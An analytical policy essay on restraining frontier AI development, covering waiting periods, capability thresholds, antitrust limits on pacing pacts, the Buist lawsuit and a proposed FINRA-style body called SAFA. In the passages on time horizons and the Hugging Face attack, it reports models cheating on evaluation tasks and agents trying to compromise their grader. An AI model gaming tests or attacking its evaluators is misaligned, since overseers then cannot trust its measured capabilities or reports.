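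The wait costs less time than it appears to, because the developer's researchers can go on using the old model. Suppose the new model would make research s times as fast as the old one does. In a wait of W days, the researchers complete work that would have taken W/s days with the new model, so they lose

W × (1 − 1/s) days.

If s is 1.5, a 60-day wait delays a developer by 20 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait delays it by less than 5. If s is 3, the 60-day wait causes a 40-day delay. This is useful because the rule slows a developer more when its models are accelerating research more. But the delay is never more than W days per model, so the total depends on how many models a developer has to stop for.

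A developer could therefore avoid the rule by improving in small steps. If Larkfield trains four models in a row, each 5% better than the last by some agreed measure, it can deny that any of them was significantly more capable, even though the fourth is nearly 22% better than the model Larkfield started from. An adjudicator could compare each model with the last one that went through a wait, but would still need the agreed measure. Firms behind the frontier will want an exemption, since their new models don't advance it. The leaders will say an exemption lets everyone else catch up during the wait.

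A ban on recursive self-improvement would most hurt firms that have automated most of their research, and they would dispute what counts as improving the next model. An engineer who uses the new model to fix a bug in the company's data-storage software may also make the next training run faster, but few people would call that recursive self-improvement. Banning such uses would stop ordinary work, but exempting them could leave a large loophole.

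### Open weights

It is clear whether a model's parameters have been published, so a rule against publishing them is easy to apply once somebody has decided which models are too dangerous to publish. The argument for such a rule is that publication can't be undone. Barnett classes the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, and says the top open models are around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

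The adjudicator would have to judge a published model by what others could turn it into. Users can remove its safeguards with a little more training, so testing it with the safeguards on would miss the danger. The publisher will object that testing without safeguards makes its model look worse than a closed competitor's, which testers might judge with all its protections in place. The adjudicator could respond by testing both models without safeguards and then giving the closed developer credit for protections it can keep in force.

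A rule that restricted only open weights would fall most heavily on developers that publish their models, such as China's DeepSeek, and on businesses that run those models on their own machines. They could point out that the worst incident of the summer involved closed models in OpenAI's own tests. That is a good argument against singling out open weights, but it does not show that OpenAI's models would have been safe to publish.

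### Different lines for the same model

Leading developers already apply capability thresholds to their own models, but the thresholds cover different things. In its September 2026 post *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level on its cybersecurity scale. The company began a limited rollout two days later and reserved the full hacking capabilities for a small group of testers.

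Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers known chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 covers novel ones. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. If a rule set its threshold at significant help for such groups, the model would cross it.

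Astra could become better at hacking than anyone in the world without getting any closer to the CB-1 or CB-2 thresholds. This does no harm while each developer uses its own thresholds to decide on its own safeguards. But if a shared rule lets developers choose which set of thresholds applies to them, each will choose one that its model passes.

A common body might restrict models that fail either scheme, or only those that fail both. Suppose each scheme flags 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of harmless ones, and the two schemes' mistakes are independent.

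| Models restricted | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models caught |
|---|---|---|
| Those that fail one chosen scheme | 70% | 10% |
| Those that fail either scheme | 91% | 19% |
| Those that fail both schemes | 49% | 1% |

If these rates stand in for p and q in the penalty model, the gap between them is widest when a model is caught for failing either scheme, so that option needs the smallest penalty. But it also catches nearly one in five harmless models, whose developers would have strong reason to leave. Real schemes would probably share some mistakes, which would shrink the differences between these options.

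Anthropic also has a threshold for automated research, a sustained twofold speed-up, which may soon face a dispute. According to WPXI, METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" around twice as fast as a year earlier, and METR's researchers believed that help from AI was much of the reason.

A rival could call that a breach. Anthropic could reply that part of the gain didn't come from AI. If AI made progress 1.6 times as fast, and extra chips and staff made it 1.25 times as fast, together they would double the pace, but AI alone would fall well short of that. Anthropic could add that well-specified tasks are only part of research and that one comparison doesn't establish a sustained change. These are fair points, so a rule must specify what has to double, compared with which period and for how long, and whether gains from other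 sources count.

### Is GPT-5.6 Sol over the limit?

A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It seems like a good basis for a rule about autonomy because it puts very different models on one scale, in hours.

Suppose a rule restricts models with a 50% time horizon above 16 hours. In June 2026 METR published three figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours. The figures differ because METR scored the model's cheating in different ways. The model would comply with the rule by the lowest figure and breach it by the other two. METR said none of the figures was robust.

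How testers score cheating can greatly change a model's measured horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 32 hours. It succeeds honestly in three, cheats in four and fails in three. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30%, so its 50% horizon is probably shorter than 32 hours. If the testers throw out the four cheated attempts, it has succeeded in three out of six, or 50%, so its horizon is about 32 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70%, and the horizon is longer still.

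OpenAI would presumably want cheating to count as failure, because a model that tricks the grader has not done the task and no customer would pay for the result. This is the most natural reading of "completes", but it means a model could stay within the limit because it cheats. If its developer then trains it to stop cheating, and it does some of those tasks properly, its horizon goes up and could breach the limit.

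A rival would say that the rule exists to catch dangerous models, and that a model that can fool its testers should not be treated more leniently for it. The agents in the Hugging Face attack also tried to compromise the system that was grading them. Yet counting every cheat as a success may credit the model with work it cannot do. Excluding cheated attempts would be a compromise, but it would discard evidence about the tasks on which the model cheated, which may well be the hardest.

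If time horizons double every four months, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours amounts to about a year and a half of progress, which is similar to the extra year or two that Amodei hopes to gain by pacing.

The rule should name a scoring method in advance. That would settle this case, though testers would have to decide which attempts were cheating. The rule would also have to assign the burden of proof. METR itself doesn't trust the figures for OpenAI's model, so they can't show whether it is under or over the limit. The model would therefore stay restricted if OpenAI had to prove compliance, but would be unrestricted if the adjudicator had to prove a breach. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so a lower limit would be easier to apply, but more models would already be over it.

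Even when nobody disputes the scoring, a model's result can also depend on the harness, the software that connects it to a test. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether models can work out what to do in unfamiliar interactive environments. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. A rule that restricted models scoring above 80% would cover Astra only if it counted the second result.

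ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure, which makes sense for ranking models. A safety rule should probably use the higher figure, because a developer or a thief could run the model with the better harness. But that figure depends partly on how much work went into the harness. A developer that doesn't do this work will get a lower score, and its customers may build a better harness after the ruling.

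### The tools that defenders need

The strongest objection to singling out a capability is that it serves both attack and defence. A model that finds flaws in software helps criminals break in, but it also helps the owner fix the flaws first. Amodei wrote in November that AI systems "are likely to be among our best tools" for defending against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. Parekh reports that Anthropic has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems, using its own models to find many of them. This is the company's count, and many of the flaws may have been minor, but a flat ban on models that can hack would have slowed that work.

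Automated research raises the same problem. If AI speeds up safety research as much as everything else, slowing automated research may gain nothing. Pachocki expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring, but thinks progress there is unlikely to be fast enough to allow pretraining to speed up as much as AI could make possible. Nobody can check this forecast yet. If he is right, the objection weakens, because slowing both equally would still leave more time to study each model before the next one.

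A rule could restrict uses and users instead of the capability itself. OpenAI does this by keeping Astra's full hacking capabilities for selected testers, and Anthropic does it by letting safety teams use a new model during the 14-day wait. This seems better than a flat ban, but someone has to decide which work is defensive. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, showed how to train AI systems from human preferences, partly to make the systems safer. Under a waiting period, a developer could truthfully have described that project as safety research, even though the method later helped turn GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT.

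The idea of favouring some technologies over others predates these companies' plans. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named it differential technological development in a 2002 paper on existential risks. He thought a ban on a commercially valuable technology would be very hard to make watertight, at least if the technology needed no rare materials or large plants. Societies could still try to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biology, this meant advancing vaccines and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons.

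Frontier AI is hard to fit into this scheme. A regulator can fund a vaccine and forbid a weapon because they are separate products, but the AI model that patches a hospital's network may also be able to break into it. Bostrom's reason for doubting bans is weaker for frontier AI, though, because training currently requires large data centers.

Bostrom doesn't say who should choose. He writes that we have some power over the order in which technologies arrive, but adds in brackets that how much depends on how we define "we". Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in a 2022 paper on differential technology development, written mainly for governments and others who can influence research. They cite support for low-emission technologies as a precedent. That is some help, but solar panels are easy to tell apart from coal plants, so a government that subsidises them doesn't have to settle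 disputes over which is which.

More recent proposals for restraint also leave open much of the choice of which technologies to restrict. Barnett would restrict research that makes AI more capable in general, but leaves the exact scope undefined. Finke recommends that countries begin with limits for a fixed period and create an organisation to specify the later conditions.

The developers have been quicker to choose, and some of their choices suit them. Zuckerberg wants companies to use most of their compute to serve users, and Meta has billions of users. Amodei wants a waiting period, and Anthropic already observes a short one. OpenAI's proposed perplexity limit may suit OpenAI less, because it would first restrict the developer with the best pretraining. But apart from a single figure for Microsoft, the scores of OpenAI's rivals are not public, so outsiders can't tell which developer that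 is.

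## Does competition law allow rival developers to agree on restraint?

Any of these developers could adopt its preferred limit alone without breaking American competition law, but if several of them agreed on a limit, a court might treat them as a cartel.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits "every contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". A plaintiff must first show that separate firms made an agreement, so a developer that slows down on its own does not violate it. Read literally, the section would outlaw most ordinary business contracts, so courts condemn only unreasonable restraints and use two tests to identify them.

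Under the rule of reason, a court weighs an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. The per se rule covers kinds of agreement that are so likely to do harm that courts condemn them without considering a justification. These include agreements to fix prices, share out customers or limit output.

Suppose two rival developers, Larkfield and Brennock, agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ operations for a year. If a court treats this as a naked limit on output, meaning one whose only purpose is to restrict production, their evidence about safety is irrelevant. If the court instead applies the rule of reason, their customers would have to prove that the agreement harmed competition, and the firms could respond. The law firm Holland & Knight thinks the court's choice of test decides the outcome for a pacing agreement.

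Courts have good reason to be suspicious of rivals who agree to slow down. Two firms that want to slow down face the same prisoner's dilemma as two firms that want to raise prices, because each gains by competing while the other holds back. Competition law deliberately leaves firms that want to raise prices in that dilemma, since their customers benefit. A plaintiff's lawyer could present the payoff table for Larkfield and Brennock, in which both firms do better by agreeing not to race, as a description of a cartel.

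### Good motives in court

In the 1930s, major American oil companies arranged to buy surplus gasoline from small refiners, who would otherwise have dumped it on the market. The companies said they were protecting the industry from ruinous competition and that federal officials had known about the plan. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that agreements to manipulate prices are illegal per se, whatever problem they are meant to solve. It also held that tacit approval from officials gave the companies no immunity, so encouraging remarks from a minister or the White House would not protect AI developers either.

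*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is the most awkward precedent for rival developers, because the defence rested on safety. The society's code of ethics barred engineers from competing on price for a job, arguing that cheap engineering could endanger the public. The Court called this defence a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", as quoted in Felstead's *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026). It added that an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act. Even under the rule of reason, a court considers only whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, so safety counts only if it can be shown to benefit competition.

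In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers in Washington who represented poor people accused of crimes had agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their fees. Many people sympathised with the lawyers because the fees were so low, but the Supreme Court applied the per se rule anyway. It compared the rule to speed limits and bans on stunt flying over crowded areas, which apply even to a driver or pilot who would have done no harm.

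The lawyers wanted more money, whereas the developers could say they were giving up revenue. But a shared slowdown would also let the developers postpone expensive training runs without losing customers to each other, so a court might doubt that safety was their only motive.

### The case for the rule of reason

The developers' best starting point is *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court considered a limit on the number of televised college football games. The Court said that limits on output are ordinarily illegal per se. It then applied the rule of reason, because a sports league can't exist unless its members agree on some things. (The limit was illegal under that test too.)

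Developers could argue that common safety tests also require rivals to agree, and that a limit on releasing untested models is a necessary part of the testing programme. They could then argue that the programme would help competition. Customers can't easily tell whether a model will lie about its work or attack someone else's servers, so developers struggle to win business by being careful. Common tests would let customers compare models, and a rule against releasing untested ones would stop firms from avoiding the comparison.

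This argument is fairly strong for common release conditions but much weaker for a compute cap, because a cap does not help customers judge which model is safer.

Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, suggests that a court might be more lenient towards a monitored pause triggered by a failed test, because the risks from frontier AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. But a collapsing bridge also harms people who were not party to the engineer's contract, so the developers would have to persuade the Court that the larger scale of the harm from AI justifies a different rule.

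An unnamed antitrust expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) thinks that weighing safety against lost competition is beyond the antitrust agencies' remit and expertise. The expert warns that if safety can justify harm to competition, so can whatever other social goals are in fashion. Another expert thinks the rule of reason can handle any legitimate cooperation that is currently needed.

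A company may stay out of a pact even if it would probably win in court. Felstead points to the years of litigation, triple damages, follow-on class actions and lawsuits from state attorneys general. In the payoff model, joint pacing is worth 3 to each firm and an open race is worth 2. If r is the probability that a court condemns the pact and D is the resulting loss to each firm, the pact is worth 3 − rD. That is more than the race is worth only if rD is less than 1. If r is 25%, for example, D must be less than 4.

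The features that would make a pact work also increase r. Felstead notes that commitments, duties to notify rivals, verification and penalties for leaving are all evidence of an agreement. An adjudicator can deter cheating only if its powers are clear, but plaintiffs would cite those powers first as evidence.

### From incident reports to an agreed halt

No court has ruled on an AI pacing agreement, so the ranking below is a judgement based on these cases.

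| Agreement | What each firm still decides alone | Risk under section 1 | What would increase the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident data | Everything about its own models | Low | Including release dates or research plans |
| Common tests | What to do about the results | Fairly low | Showing rivals unreleased models |
| Common release conditions | When to train, and how to meet the conditions | Moderate | Conditions that newcomers can't afford to meet |
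| Compute cap | How to use the compute it is allowed | High | Quotas that preserve each firm's market share |
| Agreed halt | Very little about its next model | Highest | Penalties for resuming early |

After its September incident, OpenAI could have warned its rivals that agents can reach a chatbot through DNS. They could then have closed the same gap without anyone limiting output. But if OpenAI had added that the repair would delay its next model by six weeks, it would have revealed its release schedule to them. Developers already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, though Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details about how it works.

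OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025. According to Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, they focused on already public models, perhaps because they feared that working on unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention. If so, antitrust risk is already limiting safety work, because testing after release comes too late to prevent the first harm. An outside evaluator could test unreleased models and pass on only the safety findings.

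A release condition can delay a product, but a firm that meets it quickly can still get ahead. A compute cap gives a firm no such advantage for being safer, so it looks much more like an ordinary limit on output, even though it applies to an input.

The companies can reduce the antitrust risk by each signing a separate contract with the same auditor. Felstead considers this more defensible than a direct pact, though one developer's failed test would still stop another's product. Embedded evaluators are safer still if each company decides on its own to admit them.

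Holland & Knight says a court would view an agreement to invest jointly in safety research, with each firm setting its own timetable, very differently from an agreement to slow down together. This is sensible legal advice, but it doesn't solve the prisoner's dilemma, because firms that set their own timetables still have an incentive to race.

### What existing protections cover

Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. That is true for the safer entries in the table, where three existing forms of protection are useful.

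The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. Such research can include experiments, prototype testing and exchanging results. Defendants can recover legal fees in some cases, and partners who notify the authorities can limit damages to a plaintiff's actual losses rather than triple that amount. A joint project to find out why models deceive their testers could qualify, but a compute cap or a halt would not because, as Felstead points out, the Act expressly excludes agreements that restrict output.

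Companies can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a specific plan they have proposed. A favourable letter about common tests would be reassuring, but one approving a halt would be less so, because state attorneys general and customers could still sue, and the department could change its mind. The procedure covers only proposed conduct, so it can't clear anything the developers have already agreed.

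In a 2014 joint statement on cybersecurity, the department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of technical information about threats, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. OpenAI's warning about DNS would fall well within that description. The statement did not cover competitively sensitive information such as prices, output or strategic plans, and according to a legal commentary on Mondaq, it probably does not settle questions about the pace of development or release timing.

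In 2015 Congress went further and exempted exchanges of cyber-threat information from the antitrust laws if the purpose was cybersecurity. The exemption might cover sharing some AI safety research, but a finding that a model lies to its users may not count as cyber-threat information.

The agencies also had broader guidelines on collaboration between competitors, with "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to do harm. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, over the dissent of Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC. They have since opened a public inquiry into the subject.

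### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They hope to represent paying subscribers across the country. Their case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, makes a single claim under section 1 and seeks triple damages and an injunction, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026).

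The plaintiffs allege that the cartel formed largely in public. They say Amodei proposed an agreement on 12 September and that Musk, Altman and Hassabis accepted it the same day. Two days later, Altman said that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". The plaintiffs also allege that a working group of company representatives had met regularly since July. They say OpenAI's global policy chief confirmed on 15 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been working together for several weeks.

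The public statements are weak evidence of an agreement to slow down, because the only specific promise in the replies was Altman's promise to admit evaluators, which OpenAI can do alone. The plaintiffs also cite the July statement, but it asked for government support, and American law generally protects competitors who petition the government together. The working group could matter more, because plaintiffs must allege facts that make an agreement plausible under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), and regular private meetings help them do that. But if the members discussed only tests and evaluators, the meetings are probably harmless.

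The plaintiffs allege that subscribers will pay the same price for models that improve more slowly than they would have under competition. They call this a quality-adjusted overcharge. As an invented example, suppose 20 million people each pay $240 a year, and the slowdown makes their subscriptions worth 5% less. Each loses $12, for a total of $240 million, or $720 million once damages are tripled. The companies could survive paying that, but an injunction would do more to prevent restraint because it could end the pact.

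Proving the 5% would be hard. The plaintiffs concede that the effect has not yet shown up in products, because development takes months. Later, they would still have to show how good the models would have been without an agreement. OpenAI's pauses don't help the plaintiffs much, because OpenAI can attribute the pauses to its own security failures.

A recent decision in another case suggests how serious this problem is. Consumers claimed that Google's agreements to be the default search engine held back innovation. Judge Rita Lin dismissed their claims because the consumers had no evidence that better search options would otherwise have been available, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

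The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), they accept that a company may slow down alone for safety reasons and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says AI could "kill us all" if private agreements between these companies control its safety.

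The case is still at an early stage, and as of early October the initial case conference was scheduled for 23 December. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to let it separate (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, published 16 November). That ruling did not decide whether there was an agreement or any harm.

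### Who could grant an exemption?

Amodei anticipated the problem in his September essay, where he asked the government to mediate discussions between the laboratories "or at least enable" them by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The lawsuit cites both this request and Altman's reply that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*).

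Altman and Amodei disagree less than it seems, because they are discussing different activities. Altman is right that a company needs no exemption to admit evaluators or publish test results, while Amodei wants rivals to discuss matters much closer to output. But a waiver for those discussions would not cover an agreement that resulted from them. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

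Few competition officials support the request. Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading firms would use both to keep out competitors. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, says existing laws deal with dangerous or defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division in the same period, thinks firms don't need to coordinate to make safe products, and that legitimate safety work needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Mondaq quotes all three.

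Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks instead. Most experts who responded to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One expert pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

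Kanter's answer works for incident reports and common tests, but it doesn't help developers who think the danger comes from the speed of the race, because they want to limit output as a safety measure. Ferguson's concern applies most strongly to them, since a group exempt from competition law could set limits that suit its members and leave newcomers behind.

Associate Attorney General Stanley Woodward, who was running the antitrust division in September, also thought existing law could accommodate coordination on safety. But he offered to meet any frontier laboratory with a concern, and his department was reportedly considering new guidance. Guidance would be useful for the safer agreements. It would protect a slowdown much less than the word "waiver" suggests, because it governs only how the agencies use their discretion. Courts might find it persuasive, but subscribers and state attorneys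 general could still sue. Only Congress can create a new exemption that binds them.

Felstead proposes two changes Congress could make. It could amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act to permit limits on output that are demonstrably linked to reducing risk, such as a pause after a model shows a new dangerous capability. The process would have to be transparent, time-limited and open to review. Alternatively, Congress could exempt exchanges of information about frontier AI risks from antitrust law, as it did for information about cyber threats in 2015.

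The second proposal is easier to write and harder to abuse, but it would protect only information sharing. The first could protect a slowdown, but someone would have to decide whether each limit reduces risk or only benefits the companies. If the companies decided that themselves, Ferguson would have a point.

### Restraint by order

A law that forced every developer to slow down would avoid most of these antitrust risks. Suppose Congress required a 60-day wait before a developer could use a new frontier model for research. Larkfield and Brennock would both wait because the law required it, not because they had agreed to. Felstead says that complying with a binding legal mandate is plainly not a conspiracy among competitors. The legislation Amodei outlined in November would take this route. If the two firms privately agreed to wait 90 days, the extra 30 days would carry all the risks of a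 private agreement.

A state can also order a restraint. In *Parker v. Brown* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a California programme that restricted raisin sales to keep prices up, because the state had imposed it. Under later cases, private firms that rely on this protection must show that the state clearly adopted the policy and actively supervises it, so a governor's endorsement of an industry pact would not be enough.

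Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement that the federal government has approved and supervises for national defence purposes. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 to let competitors coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. Using it to hold back production would stretch the law. It would also need a government that wanted a slowdown, and President Trump has said he does not want one.

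### Article 101

Developers that sell in Europe must also comply with Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits agreements that restrict competition, in particular those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". A pacing agreement could fall into several of these categories.

European regulators have punished an agreement that concerned only technology. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers could reply that the carmakers held back a safer product, whereas their own agreement would hold back a more dangerous one. To qualify for an exception, that agreement would still have to promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of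 the benefit, impose only necessary restrictions and leave real competition in place. An agreement on common tests could plausibly meet these conditions, but an agreement to halt development could do so only if the halt counted as progress.

The competition lawyer Stijn Huijts thinks carefully structured discussions of common safety standards may be possible if they don't prevent other firms from entering the market or growing. He also finds that the EU AI Act generally leaves out internal research models, so developers could not claim that it required them to slow that research.

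## Could a body run by the industry do the policing?

Competition law is most tolerant of agreements on common tests and incident reports, which make up most of what the industry's planned body would do. Policing also requires someone to investigate a member that may have broken a rule, decide the case, and make the member accept the result even if it would rather leave.

The industry already has a shared organisation, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It supports safety research, writes up good practice and briefs policymakers. In 2025 its members also agreed to tell each other about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities they find. But the forum has no published procedure for hearing complaints against members, and no power to fine them or stop their training runs.

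### What SAFA would do

Most of what is known about SAFA comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information in September 2026. The fullest account of their claims is in Chinese, in 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, spell out how laboratories should carry out their existing promises, and accredit auditors.

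The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some testing, but some members think it has too few resources. The group also had not settled who could join SAFA or how to define a frontier model. It did not expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta or many open-source developers, though SAFA's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. Nobody has set out SAFA's enforcement powers, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

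As reported, SAFA would set safety standards but would have no role in slowing AI development. In July, Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* called for a standards body that could go as far as "coordinating a slowdown in development among the Frontier Labs". The founders may have dropped this idea because of their antitrust exposure, or the leaks may have left it out.

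The three companies originally wanted federal backing. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report, also based on unnamed sources, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees American financial markets. According to Stan, a draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration. 李 attributes the failure to opposition from Zuckerberg and Huang, and reports that the White House told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

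The companies had not announced a launch by early December. Potential leaders reportedly included Sriram Krishnan, a former Trump adviser, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Biden. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, was a possible scientific adviser, which would be awkward if SAFA also had to accredit METR. The signatories of the White House's voluntary AI accord have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, so they may choose their auditors before SAFA exists to accredit them.

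On 4 December, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended the launch of AI principles at Buckingham Palace. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) says the principles aren't meant to shape a future regulatory system. Hassabis, who stopped running Google's AI work in August, said he would devote more time to policy, so he remains the main advocate of a standards body.

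### How FINRA disciplines a broker

SAFA is reportedly modeled on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. Suppose a brokerage called Tarn Street Securities has been making pointless trades in its customers' accounts to collect commissions.

Tarn Street has to belong to FINRA. The Securities Exchange Act requires almost every firm that trades with the public to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one for ordinary brokerages. FINRA's investigators can demand documents and testimony, and can seek to bar people from the industry for refusing.

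If the investigators think Tarn Street broke the rules, they need permission from a separate office within FINRA to file a complaint. The complaint must state what the firm did and which rules it broke. Tarn Street can settle, as most firms do, or ask for a hearing. A panel, usually one professional hearing officer and two people with industry experience, then hears the evidence. It can dismiss the charges, or it can fine, suspend or expel the firm.

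Tarn Street has 25 days to appeal to the National Adjudicatory Council, a FINRA committee with more members from outside the industry than from inside it. If the firm loses again, it can appeal to the SEC, which reviews the record afresh and can cancel or reduce the penalty. After that, it can ask a federal appeals court to decide whether the SEC had enough evidence and applied the law correctly.

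This order would suit AI disputes quite well. People who know the trade hear the case first, when the facts are hardest to untangle, and people with less at stake in the industry can then correct their mistakes. But a voluntary body could copy only part of this arrangement.

| Power | Where FINRA gets it | What a voluntary SAFA could have |
|---|---|---|
| Making firms join | Federal statute | Persuasion |
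| Demanding records | Rules approved by the SEC and backed by statute | A contract that members may be free to end |
| Imposing fines | Federal statute and FINRA's rules | Damages for breach of contract |
| Shutting a firm out of the market | Federal statute | Loss of membership and of SAFA's approval |
| Review by outsiders | The SEC and the courts, under statute | An arbitrator, if members agree to one |

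Even FINRA's fines depend on its power to exclude. In *Fiero v. FINRA* (2011), a federal appeals court held that FINRA could not sue to collect about $1 million from a firm it had expelled. Brokers usually pay because they can't stay in business otherwise. SAFA could sue under a contract, but American courts generally refuse to enforce contractual penalties far above the likely loss, and the harm done by an early training run would be hard to estimate in dollars.

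In the penalty model for Larkfield and Brennock, deterrence requires (p − q)F ≥ g, where p and q are the chances that the body punishes a guilty and an innocent firm, F is the penalty and g is the gain from racing. If a member can resign instead of accepting a penalty, F can't be larger than V, the value of staying in. Since p − q is at most 1, the body can deter racing only if

V ≥ g.

If racing is worth 1 and membership is worth 0.6, even an inspector who never makes a mistake can't deter racing. The value of membership, V, is nearly the whole business for a brokerage, but for a frontier developer in SAFA it might be some goodwill, useful warnings from other members and a certificate that customers like.

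Statutory power doesn't guarantee a tough regulator, either. Kahn quotes FINRA's former enforcement chief, Brad Bennett, who says some larger brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. When FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises on securities lawsuits, thought at least 13 qualified. SLCG relied on public records, so FINRA may have been right about some of those firms, but labelling none of them still seems too few.

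### Alpine Securities

A legal challenge to FINRA shows what would happen if the government gave an industry body real power over developers. In 2022 a FINRA panel ordered the expulsion of Alpine Securities, a Utah brokerage, and told it to stop certain practices. Alpine appealed within FINRA. FINRA then accused it of violating the order to stop and began an expedited case that could have expelled the firm before any review by the SEC.

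Alpine sued, arguing that FINRA, a private company, was unconstitutionally exercising government power. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington agreed in part. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may help carry out federal law only if a government agency supervises it and has the final say. An expelled brokerage might go out of business before the SEC could review its case, so the court barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the time to request a review had passed. The court let FINRA's case against Alpine continue. The ruling was preliminary and addressed only whether Alpine was likely to succeed. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal.

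As a private club, SAFA could expel members on whatever terms they had signed. But Hassabis wants testing to become compulsory for models sold in the United States once the tests have proved "effective and robust". If a law gave SAFA the power to keep a model off the market, a developer could cite *Alpine* and argue that an agency had to confirm the decision before it took effect. Releasing the model while the agency deliberated would defeat the purpose of blocking it. Congress could avoid this by imposing a waiting period itself, during which SAFA would test the model and an agency would review the result.

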